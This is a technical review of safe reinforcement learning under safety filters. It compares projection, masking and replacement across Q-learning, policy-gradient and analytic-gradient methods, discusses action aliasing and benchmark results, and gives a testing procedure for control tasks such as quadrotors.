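The second claim resembles Alshiekh and colleagues' argument about shields. Both cover Q-learning with a table of values but add little for PPO or TD3 with neural networks.

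In the paper's experiments, filtered SAC agents did at least as well as unfiltered ones. The agents drove a simulated car either to a goal among four pillars or around a circle inside a square wall. The stricter of two filters simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback controller, and accepted the action if this brought the car nearly to a stop. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs per task. The paper does not show that the filter was perfect, so the experiment suggests that a good approximation can be enough.

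### Q-learning with projected actions

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that projection generally disrupts Q-learning. In their analysis, the algorithm learns values that are reliable only for safe actions, but the agent then picks the highest-valued action from all actions, safe or unsafe, and projects it into the safe set.

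Suppose the safe actions run from −1 to 1. The action −0.5 is worth 2, the action 1 is worth 1, and the network estimates that the unsafe action 3 is worth 5. The agent picks 3, the system executes 1 instead, and the agent earns 1 when it could have earned 2.

With two-dimensional actions, this can happen even if the values are correct and have a single smooth peak. For example, let Q = −(x² + xy + y²), where x = a₁ − 2 and y = a₂, and suppose a₁ must not exceed 1. The peak at (2, 0) projects to (1, 0), where Q = −1. The best safe action is (1, 0.5), where Q = −0.75.

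Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the safe action with the highest value instead, both when the agent acts and when the algorithm computes its target. This is the continuous counterpart of masking in DQN. If the values are correct for all safe actions, the resulting policy is the best safe one, because a better safe policy would have to choose a safe action with a higher value in some state. With continuous actions, finding the highest-value action requires solving an optimisation problem at every step.

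Recording proposed actions also solves the problem, as it did for DQN in the previous section. The estimate for 3 falls to 1, and the agent then prefers −0.5. Q-learning therefore needs no change if it trains on proposed actions. This follows from the theorem on perfect filters, not from the analysis by Gros and colleagues, which concerns values learned for safe actions.

### Policy gradients through a projection

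For policy gradients, the answer depends on whether the policy draws its actions at random. A random policy under projection executes actions at the exact edge of the safe set with positive probability, so the probability density that the usual formula needs does not exist there. Gros and colleagues prove that the correct gradient is

∇J = E[∇log π(a|s) · A(s, â)]

where a is the proposed action, â is the executed one, and A is the advantage under the corrected policy. Their proof first replaces the projection with a smooth approximation that sends nearby proposals to different actions. The density of an executed action is then the density of its proposal times a stretching factor. This factor does not depend on the policy's weights, so it drops out of the gradient, and the result still holds as the approximation approaches the true projection.

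This is the same update that the naive tuple gives, so A2C needs no correction factor. The formula was tested on a simulated two-dimensional system that had to stay inside a circle, but it was not compared with an incorrect gradient.

For a deterministic policy, such as the actor in DDPG or TD3, the gradient needs an extra factor if the critic rates the executed action:

∇J = E[∇π(s) · M(s) · ∇Q(s, â)]

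The matrix M describes how the executed action moves when the proposed action changes slightly. Inside the safe set, the two actions move together, so M leaves the gradient unchanged. At a flat edge, M removes the component of the gradient perpendicular to the edge.

Suppose a₁ must not exceed 1, so a proposal of (1.5, 0.3) becomes (1, 0.3). If the critic's slope at the corrected action is (2, 0.5), the correct update direction for the proposal is (0, 0.5). Without M, the algorithm would also push a₁ further beyond the limit. This push doesn't affect the executed action in this state, but it changes network weights that also determine the policy's actions in other states, and may make those actions worse.

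At a curved edge, M also shrinks movements along the edge. If the safe set is a circle of radius 1 and the proposal is at distance 2 from its centre, a small movement of the proposal parallel to the edge moves the executed action half as far. At a corner where the limits block every direction, M is zero.

### Action aliasing

An algorithm can follow the correct gradient and still make no progress. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) attribute this to action aliasing, their term for projection mapping many unsafe proposals to the same safe action. They compare its effects when the projection is part of the environment and when it is a differentiable layer at the end of the policy network. Such a layer computes both the safe action and how that action changes with the proposal, so gradients can pass through it.

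Suppose a task has a single step, the safe interval runs from −1 to 1, and the reward for executing action a is −(a − 0.5)². The best action is 0.5. Proposed actions of 1.5 and 3 are both corrected to 1, so both earn −0.25.

When the projection is part of the environment, the critic learns the values of proposed actions. A perfect critic gives proposals of 1, 1.5 and 3 the same value, −0.25, so its slope beyond 1 is zero. An actor that proposes 3 therefore gets no gradient from the critic toward smaller proposals.

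With the projection in the policy, the critic is evaluated only at executed actions. The critic's slope at 1 is −1, which correctly points towards 0.5. But the executed action stays at 1 whether the proposal is 1.5 or 3, so the projection's derivative is zero, and multiplying it by the critic's slope gives zero again.

The two results agree because the value of a proposal is the value of the action it becomes:

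Q_env(s, a) = Q_pol(s, â)

By the chain rule, the slope of Q_env with respect to the proposal is M times the slope of Q_pol, so the critic's slope in the environment design already includes M. With perfect critics, both designs give a deterministic policy the same gradient wherever the projection is differentiable.

A real critic's imperfections can help the environment design. A neural network may smooth the kink at 1 and leave a small slope beyond it, which can lead the actor back to the safe set. The differentiable layer computes the zero slope exactly, so the policy design always loses this information. With several action dimensions, M loses rank, so it passes on fewer independent directions than there are dimensions. With two dimensions, one direction remains at an edge of the safe set and none at a corner.

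Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the problem with a quadrotor in one fixed state, in which the best action was safe. They trained a critic and then updated a deterministic policy 50 times. Without the safety check, the policy reached the best action. When the projection was part of the environment, the policy's proposed actions never entered the safe set, and they missed the best action even after projection. When the projection was part of the policy, the proposed actions made no progress perpendicular to the edge of the safe set.

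Random policies avoid part of the problem because they try several proposals in the same state. If proposals in the one-dimensional example are normally distributed with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16 per cent of them are safe, and the policy can learn from these that lower actions earn more. With a mean of 3, only about 3 in 100,000 are safe, so the policy gets almost no signal.

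Markgraf and colleagues prove that A2C makes the same updates wherever engineers place the projection, if training starts from the same weights. This is because A2C's critic depends only on the state, and its policy update uses the probability of the proposal in both designs. They also prove that, for any algorithm, the best achievable value is the same in both designs if the safe set is convex.

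### Remedies for the missing slope

The squared reward penalty from the previous section restores the critic's slope in the environment design. It does not restore the missing direction in the policy design, because the critic's gradient still passes through M. The remedies for the policy design act directly on the policy's loss.

One adds a per-sample penalty to the actor's loss, equal to a weight w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. A proposal of 3 is 2 beyond the limit of 1. With a weight of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the penalty alone removes a fifth of the remaining distance at each update. Its gradient shrinks as the proposal approaches 1, so the proposal settles at the limit and does not continue to 0.5.

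Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic instead. This second critic estimates the discounted sum of current and future penalties for each proposal. The actor is trained to lower this sum while raising the expected reward. The penalty critic's gradient does not pass through the projection. Because the estimate includes future corrections, the gradient can also push the policy into the interior of the safe set when this makes later corrections less likely.

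### Results with TD3 and A2C

Markgraf and colleagues tested TD3, which is off-policy and deterministic, and A2C, which is on-policy and stochastic. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, stabilising a two-dimensional quadrotor, steering a simple robot around three obstacles, and controlling a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each configuration seven times and tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives mean returns with the best weight for each remedy.

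| Algorithm and design | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, projection in environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| The same, with reward penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| TD3, projection in policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| The same, with per-sample loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| The same, with penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |
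| A2C, either design | −177.1 | −66.1 | −19.5 | −14.1 |
| A2C, environment design with reward penalty | −24.6 | −50.3 | −22.0 | −13.4 |
| A2C, policy design with per-sample loss | −7.1 | −58.6 | −24.8 | — |

Without a remedy, TD3 did much worse on three of the four tasks when the projection was in the policy, partly because several runs never converged. With the better of the two remedies, the policy design matched or beat the environment design with a penalty on every task, according to the paper's statistical tests. But the policy design took about 3.5 to 12.5 times as much computing time, mostly because differentiating through the projection is slow.

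Choosing the best weight after seeing the results favours the remedies over the unmodified versions. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 for most navigation results.

A reward penalty greatly improved A2C's performance on the pendulum but harmed it in the navigation task. On the pendulum, the unmodified agent needed about 170 corrections per episode. A penalty with a weight of 0.5 reduced this to less than one and raised the return from −177.1 to −24.6. In the navigation task, where the best route passes close to obstacles, a penalty with a weight of 2 lowered the return from −19.5 to −56.1 and raised corrections from 57 to 100 per episode.

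The table omits A2C's per-sample-loss result on the energy task because the published figures are identical to TD3's, including the standard deviations. This is probably a copying error. A2C's published returns with the penalty also differ slightly between the two designs on this task, although in theory they should be equal.

TD3 and A2C also differ in whether their actions are random and in what their critics estimate, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of off-policy learning. Action aliasing hurts TD3 because its actor follows the gradient of a critic that rates actions. SAC's actor also follows such a gradient, so it may have the same weakness even though its actions are random. Markgraf and colleagues left PPO and SAC out of their analysis because both would need further derivations.

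### Gradients through a differentiable simulator

A policy gradient normally comes from sampled actions and their returns. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead uses a simulator whose equations the algorithm can differentiate. For one step, the effect of a proposal a on the reward is

∂r/∂a = (∂r/∂â + ∂r/∂s′ · ∂s′/∂â) · ∂â/∂a

The last factor is the derivative of the correction, which is M for projection. Here the algorithm can't treat the correction as an unknown part of the environment, because it needs the derivative of everything between the policy and the reward.

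The study uses short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), which differentiates through a fixed number of steps and estimates the rest of the return with a critic. SHAC limits the number of steps because gradients through long trajectories can vanish or explode.

The authors compare projection with the ray mask, which pulls every proposal towards the centre of the safe set. They prove that the ray mask's derivative has full rank for convex safe sets, so no direction disappears. They also introduce a hyperbolic version that changes safe proposals less. Applied to a safe interval from −1 to 1 within an action space from −4 to 4, the three methods give these executed actions and derivatives:

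| Proposal | Projection | Derivative | Ray mask | Derivative | Hyperbolic ray mask | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.01 |

The ordinary ray mask keeps a quarter of the gradient everywhere but changes even safe proposals considerably. The hyperbolic version stays closer to the proposal inside the safe set, but it is almost flat at 3, so a milder form of the aliasing problem returns. The paper therefore suggests adding the squared-distance loss to the ray masks as well as to projection, but warns that a large weight on this loss can backfire if the network uses a hyperbolic tangent to bound its outputs. Large updates then push the outputs to the ends of their range, where the gradient vanishes.

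Another option is to treat the ray mask's derivative as 1, which saves computation and passes the gradient on without shrinking it. This moves the policy in the right direction if the best action is safe. If the best action is unsafe, the policy settles where the line from the centre of the safe set to that action crosses the set's edge, which may not be the best safe action.

The experiments compared SHAC with PPO and SAC on pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks, with ten random seeds each. Without a safety check, SHAC found the best policies on the first two tasks but did much worse on the energy task, while PPO showed the opposite pattern. The paper attributes SHAC's worse result to the energy task's randomness, which probably made the analytic gradients uninformative.

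In the reported experiments, training with analytic gradients and safety checks performed at least as well as both unsafe training and the sampling-based algorithms. However, the averages leave out runs that failed to converge, so on their own they overstate how reliable the methods are.

The correction had mixed effects on PPO and SAC, which trained without information about it. The safety checks helped PPO on the pendulum and quadrotor, where safe behaviour also earns reward. The ray mask hindered PPO on the energy task, probably because the best actions there often lie at the edge of the safe set. SAC came close to the optimum on the pendulum by its first evaluation, but later diverged. On the quadrotor, it learned little until new data had replaced the contents of its replay buffer about twice.

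The paper attributes SAC's trouble on the pendulum to its reliance on the probabilities of its actions. The entropy bonus may contribute, because it rewards varied proposals even when they all lead to the same executed action.

### Where the claims conflict

| Source | Claim | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* | Filtering costs no performance in the long run | Perfect filter; algorithm that converges; values of proposed actions |
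| Gros and colleagues, Q-learning | Projecting the highest-valued action is generally not optimal | Values reliable only for safe actions |
| Gros and colleagues, deterministic policies | The gradient needs the factor M | Critic rates executed actions |
| Markgraf and colleagues | Both designs have the same best value | Projection onto a convex safe set |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Shielded policies include the best policy within a cost limit | Limit on expected cost; deterministic environment |

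The first two claims are compatible because they concern different value functions. The third claim does not apply to the environment design, where the critic already accounts for M.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues base their claim on a different standard of safety. In their example, the expected cost may be at most 0.5, and the best policy takes a risky action half the time. A hard safety check would block that action. The best policy within a limit on expected cost can therefore earn more reward than any policy with a hard guarantee.

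*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* recommends training any standard algorithm with the most permissive filter available and making no other changes. But on the pendulum task of Markgraf and colleagues, unmodified A2C scored −177.1, and the per-sample loss raised this to −7.1 under the same safety check. This result conflicts with the practical advice but not with the theorem, which guarantees the best safe policy only if the algorithm finds a near-optimal policy under the filter, and A2C evidently did not find one.

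Markgraf and colleagues consider the unmodified environment design a strong starting point, especially where penalties are hard to tune. They reserve the policy design for cases where better performance justifies the extra computation. If the agent performs poorly and still needs frequent corrections late in training, action aliasing is a likely cause, and a small penalty is an easy first remedy.

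## Testing algorithms under the same guarantee

Krasowski and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy algorithms by training them under the same hard safety check. The first version, from 2022, used only a pendulum, and the 2023 revision added a quadrotor. On the quadrotor, the off-policy algorithms generally earned more reward than PPO did with the same type of action. PPO's results also depended much more on which action the training program recorded. But the algorithms differed in more than their use of old data, so engineers choosing one for a new system should run their own comparison.

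### Two tasks and a shared safe region

In the pendulum task, the agent has to keep a pendulum upright, and the state consists of the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. In the quadrotor task, the agent has to hover at a height of 1 metre. The quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane, so its state has six variables: horizontal position, height, the speed in each direction, the tilt, and how fast the tilt changes. The agent controls the thrust and the tilt. Random disturbances within known bounds push the quadrotor sideways and vertically.

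Each task has one region of provably safe states, which all the algorithms share. The region has flat faces, so the inequalities Cs ≤ q describe it, with one row for each face. For each proposed action, the check computes a zonotope that encloses every possible next state. If c is its centre and the columns of G are its generators, the check accepts the action exactly when

Cc + |CG| · 1 ≤ q

where 1 is a vector of ones. Cc gives the position of the centre relative to each face, and |CG| · 1 adds the furthest that the zonotope extends towards that face. Suppose one face is a ceiling at 2 metres. An action would take the quadrotor to 1.9 metres, and two disturbances could add up to 0.05 and 0.08 metres. The highest possible position is 2.03 metres, so the check rejects the action. It accepts an action that leads to 1.8 metres, because the quadrotor then cannot end up above 1.93.

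The five set-ups were TD3, SAC and PPO with continuous actions, and DQN and PPO with discrete actions. Training took 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor, with ten random seeds for each configuration. Krasowski and colleagues then ran the trained models for 30 episodes and reported the mean reward, intervention rate and violation rate.

### Results on the quadrotor

The stated reward for each step is

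r = exp(−‖s − s\*‖ − 0.005 · ‖u‖₁)

where s\* is the target state and u is the action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 in each dimension. This reward is close to 1 at the target and falls towards 0 with distance. The published averages are all negative, however, and the paper does not explain why. They lie between −1 and 0, so the authors may have subtracted 1 from the formula. A quadrotor hovering motionless 10 centimetres from the target would then score about −0.10. Values nearer to 0 are better.

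The table gives the results with random replacement. Each cell contains the mean reward, followed by the share of steps in which the check changed the action.

| Algorithm | Kind | Actions | Executed action recorded | Proposed action recorded | Proposed action with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | On-policy | Continuous | −0.43; 86% | −0.39; 23% | −0.28; 10% |
| TD3 | Off-policy | Continuous | −0.18; 7% | −0.19; 12% | −0.21; 13% |
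| SAC | Off-policy | Continuous | −0.15; 5% | −0.15; 5% | −0.15; 5% |
| PPO | On-policy | Discrete | −0.42; 82% | −0.13; 2% | −0.11; 0% |
| DQN | Off-policy | Discrete | −0.07; 1% | −0.05; 0% | −0.06; 0% |

No agent with a safety check violated the limits. Without one, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96 after training and scored between −0.86 and −0.90. The check also improved their reward, probably because a quadrotor that stays in the safe region cannot drift far from its target.

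Discrete PPO, by contrast, scored −0.11 without a check and had a violation rate of zero over 30 episodes. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails in 9 per cent of episodes still has about a 6 per cent chance of completing 30 in a row without a failure.

With a check in place, discrete PPO did far worse when it trained on executed actions than on proposed ones, because executed actions distort the policy gradient. For continuous PPO, switching from executed to proposed actions barely changed the reward but reduced interventions from 86 to 23 per cent of steps.

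Several of PPO's weakest results lie between −0.42 and −0.44, including those with projection and executed actions. An agent may earn roughly this much when the check keeps it in the safe region and it has learned little else.

Krasowski and colleagues also averaged their training curves over all five set-ups, three off-policy and two on-policy, and found that the adaption penalty tuple gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Such averages can hide large differences between algorithms. In the table above, the mean reward over the five set-ups is −0.25 with executed actions and −0.18 with proposed actions, but discrete PPO accounts for about 85 per cent of this difference. For TD3 and SAC, recording the executed action did no harm.

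Under random replacement, the penalty mainly helped PPO. It made more difference with a failsafe controller, where it reduced interventions from 41 to 1 per cent for discrete PPO and from 17 to 4 per cent for SAC. Both also earned more reward. For continuous PPO, interventions fell from 27 to 8 per cent, but reward also fell slightly.

The best safety method also depended on the algorithm. Masking gave TD3 its best result, −0.16, but gave continuous PPO one of its worst, −0.43. With projection, SAC needed corrections in about half of all steps, but its reward fell only to about −0.20. When the algorithms trained on proposed actions without a penalty, replacement did better than projection and masking on average across the five set-ups. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues favour failsafe replacement with a penalty because it was simple to implement and among the best methods they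 tried. For discrete actions, masking is also easy to implement and worked well.

The published intervention rates for masking can't be compared with the others, because a masked agent never proposes an unsafe action. For masking, Krasowski and colleagues instead compare the average size of the safe action set during an episode with its size at the target. Their ratio, as printed, would be close to 1 for an agent that hovers at the target. But the published figure for masked TD3, which flew well, is 0.03, so the table probably gives 1 minus the ratio.

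On the pendulum, most configurations ended with nearly the same reward and hardly any interventions. PPO with projection and executed actions was the clearest exception. A task this easy can reveal a serious mistake but is not much use for ranking algorithms.

### What the benchmark leaves open

Some of the differences on the quadrotor may be due to chance. When both algorithms recorded proposed actions, DQN scored −0.05 and discrete PPO scored −0.13, but PPO's standard deviation was 0.16. The standard error of PPO's mean would be about 0.03 if all 30 episodes were independent, but episodes flown by the same trained model tend to be similar. If the ten training runs produced only ten independent results, the standard error would be 0.05, and the gap to DQN would be about 1.6 standard errors. The gap between SAC and continuous PPO is much clearer, at more than ten standard errors by the same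 calculation.

Even a clear gap between the algorithms does not show that off-policy learning caused it, because they also differed in discount factor and number of updates. On the quadrotor, γ was 0.98 for TD3 and SAC, 0.999 for PPO and 0.99999 for DQN, so the algorithms were not maximising quite the same objective. A reward 50 steps away counted for 36 per cent of its value in SAC and 95 per cent in PPO. The number of updates ranged from about 47,000 for PPO to 400,000 for DQN.

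Giving every algorithm the same number of steps favours those that reuse data. PPO might have matched them with more steps, so the results are most relevant to systems where steps are hard to collect.

Both tasks are small and involve keeping a system stable. Krasowski and colleagues argue that the results are likely to transfer to real systems, because engineers often verify real systems using a simplified model with few variables. But they found that converting the safe region into inequalities took too much computation for systems with more dimensions. The simulator drew every disturbance from the range assumed in the check, so the experiment did not test what happens when disturbances fall outside that range.

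Later results are mixed. Markgraf and colleagues found that neither TD3 nor A2C consistently outperformed the other with unmodified projection. SAC was less reliable in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* than in the 2023 benchmark. Markgraf and colleagues also cite an empirical comparison by Kasaura and colleagues (2023), but it focuses on deterministic policies and so leaves out PPO.

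Markgraf and colleagues cite experiments with real quadrotors that support scaling the penalty to the size of the correction, whereas the benchmark used a constant penalty.

### A procedure for comparing algorithms

Engineers can avoid most of these problems in their own tests:

1. Test the check before training anything. Run a random policy under it, with disturbances at the limits of their permitted range, and have a separate program compare every state with the safety specification. A random policy proposes many unsafe actions, so it exposes errors quickly. Its average reward is also a useful baseline for the trained agents.
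2. Use the same safety function, correction method, task reward, starting states and disturbances for every algorithm.
3. Give each algorithm a learning tuple that suits it. Recording executed actions for all of them would put PPO at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with its need for fresh data.
4. Use the same discount factor if possible. If an algorithm needs a different one, compare the agents by their undiscounted task reward.
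5. Allow each algorithm the same number of tuning trials, with the check in place. Then train the final agents with new random seeds.
6. Train at least ten agents for each algorithm, and include the runs that fail.
7. At regular intervals, evaluate each agent with exploration switched off and the check switched on.
8. Compare the agents after equal numbers of steps and again after equal computing time.

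The time each check takes can considerably change the result of the last step. Suppose each update takes 5 milliseconds. In 200,000 steps with the benchmark's settings, TD3 spends about 2,000 seconds on updates and PPO about 235. Ignoring simulation time, TD3 takes about eight times as long as PPO overall if each check takes 0.1 milliseconds. If each check takes 20 milliseconds, both algorithms spend another 4,000 seconds on checks, and TD3 takes only 1.4 times as long.

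This procedure shows which algorithm works better on a particular system. To find out whether old data explains the difference, engineers can train the same off-policy algorithm with replay buffers of different sizes, keeping the number and size of the updates the same. The data in a buffer of 5,000 transitions is much more recent than the data in one of 500,000. Very small buffers also contain less varied data, which can itself harm learning.

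### What to record during the test

Besides the proposed and executed actions, the program should save the task reward and any penalty at every step. Krasowski and colleagues leave the penalty out of their reward curves, so agents with and without a penalty can be compared. The program should also record how long the check and the updates take, and how often a solver fails and a backup controller acts.

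Violations need to be measured separately from the safety function φ. If φ contains an error, a program that relies on φ to count violations will miss those caused by the error. In a simulator, a separate monitor can read the true state after each step and test it against the specification.

The reward cannot replace this count. In one task in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for slipping into lava. PPO without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. An agent that reaches the goal in nine episodes out of ten and slips into the lava in the other still averages a reward of 0.8.

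The shielded agents in that task also had a few violations, because their shields allowed a small risk. With a probabilistic shield, engineers should compare the number of violations with the number the threshold permits. With a hard check, a single violation means the guarantee has failed, and they should stop the run and find out why.

Engineers should also record how many steps each agent needed to reach the required reward and stay there, because two agents can finish with the same reward even if one needed ten times as much interaction.

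### Testing with the check removed

A trained policy may perform well only because the check corrects its actions. Under replacement or projection, researchers can largely tell from the log whether this is so, because removing the check would have changed nothing in an episode without interventions. The SAC agents in the table needed an intervention in 5 per cent of steps. If interventions occurred independently across steps, only 0.6 per cent of 100-step episodes would have none.

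Engineers can't tell from the log how cautious φ is, but they can find out by running a copy of the trained policy in a simulator without the check. If few of the actions the check would have rejected lead to a violation, a more precise model could give the agent more freedom. The data from this test should not go into the replay buffer, because it comes from a process that doesn't correct the agent's actions.

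A masked policy will often do badly in this test even if it works well with its mask, because it never learned to avoid the forbidden actions.

Even a good result covers only a limited number of simulated episodes, so it cannot replace the check.

### Signs of common faults

An untrained policy proposes many unsafe actions, so a high intervention rate is normal at the start of training. The patterns below suggest a fault if they persist or appear later.

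| Sign | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A violation under a hard check | Wrong model or disturbance bound, rounding error, or an action that bypassed the check | Compare the true next state with the set that the check predicted |
| PPO still needs many interventions and earns little more than a random policy | The program trains on executed actions | Compare the stored actions with the logged proposals |
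| The agent earns a good reward but still needs many interventions | The correction is as good as the policy's own choice, or the best actions lie at the edge of the safe set | Add a small penalty and see whether interventions fall without a loss of reward |
| Interventions and task reward both fall | The penalty is too large, or the agent avoids it by avoiding the task | Lower the penalty and look at which states the agent visits |
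| The critic's estimates keep rising while the reward does not | Divergence, or targets that include rejected actions | Compare the estimates with the returns that the agent achieves |
| An off-policy agent gets worse after a change to the check | The replay buffer holds results of the old corrections | Train again with an empty buffer |
| Interventions come in long runs within an episode | Projection keeps the system near the edge of the safe set | Plot the size of the safe action set over the episode |
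| The average is good but the seeds differ widely | Some runs fail completely | Plot every run separately |

Value estimates above the highest possible true value are a sign that the critic is diverging. If no step earns more than 1, true values cannot exceed 1 / (1 − γ), which is 50 for γ = 0.98. For the benchmark's DQN agent, with γ = 0.99999, this limit is 100,000, which is so high that comparing the estimates with actual returns is more useful.

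Under projection, an on-policy agent that trains on executed actions can look the same as one that suffers from action aliasing, because both keep proposing unsafe actions and stop improving. Engineers should first inspect the stored actions, which takes only a few minutes. If the program recorded the proposals correctly, engineers can add a penalty based on the size of the correction. If the agent then starts to move its proposals towards the safe set, aliasing was probably the cause.
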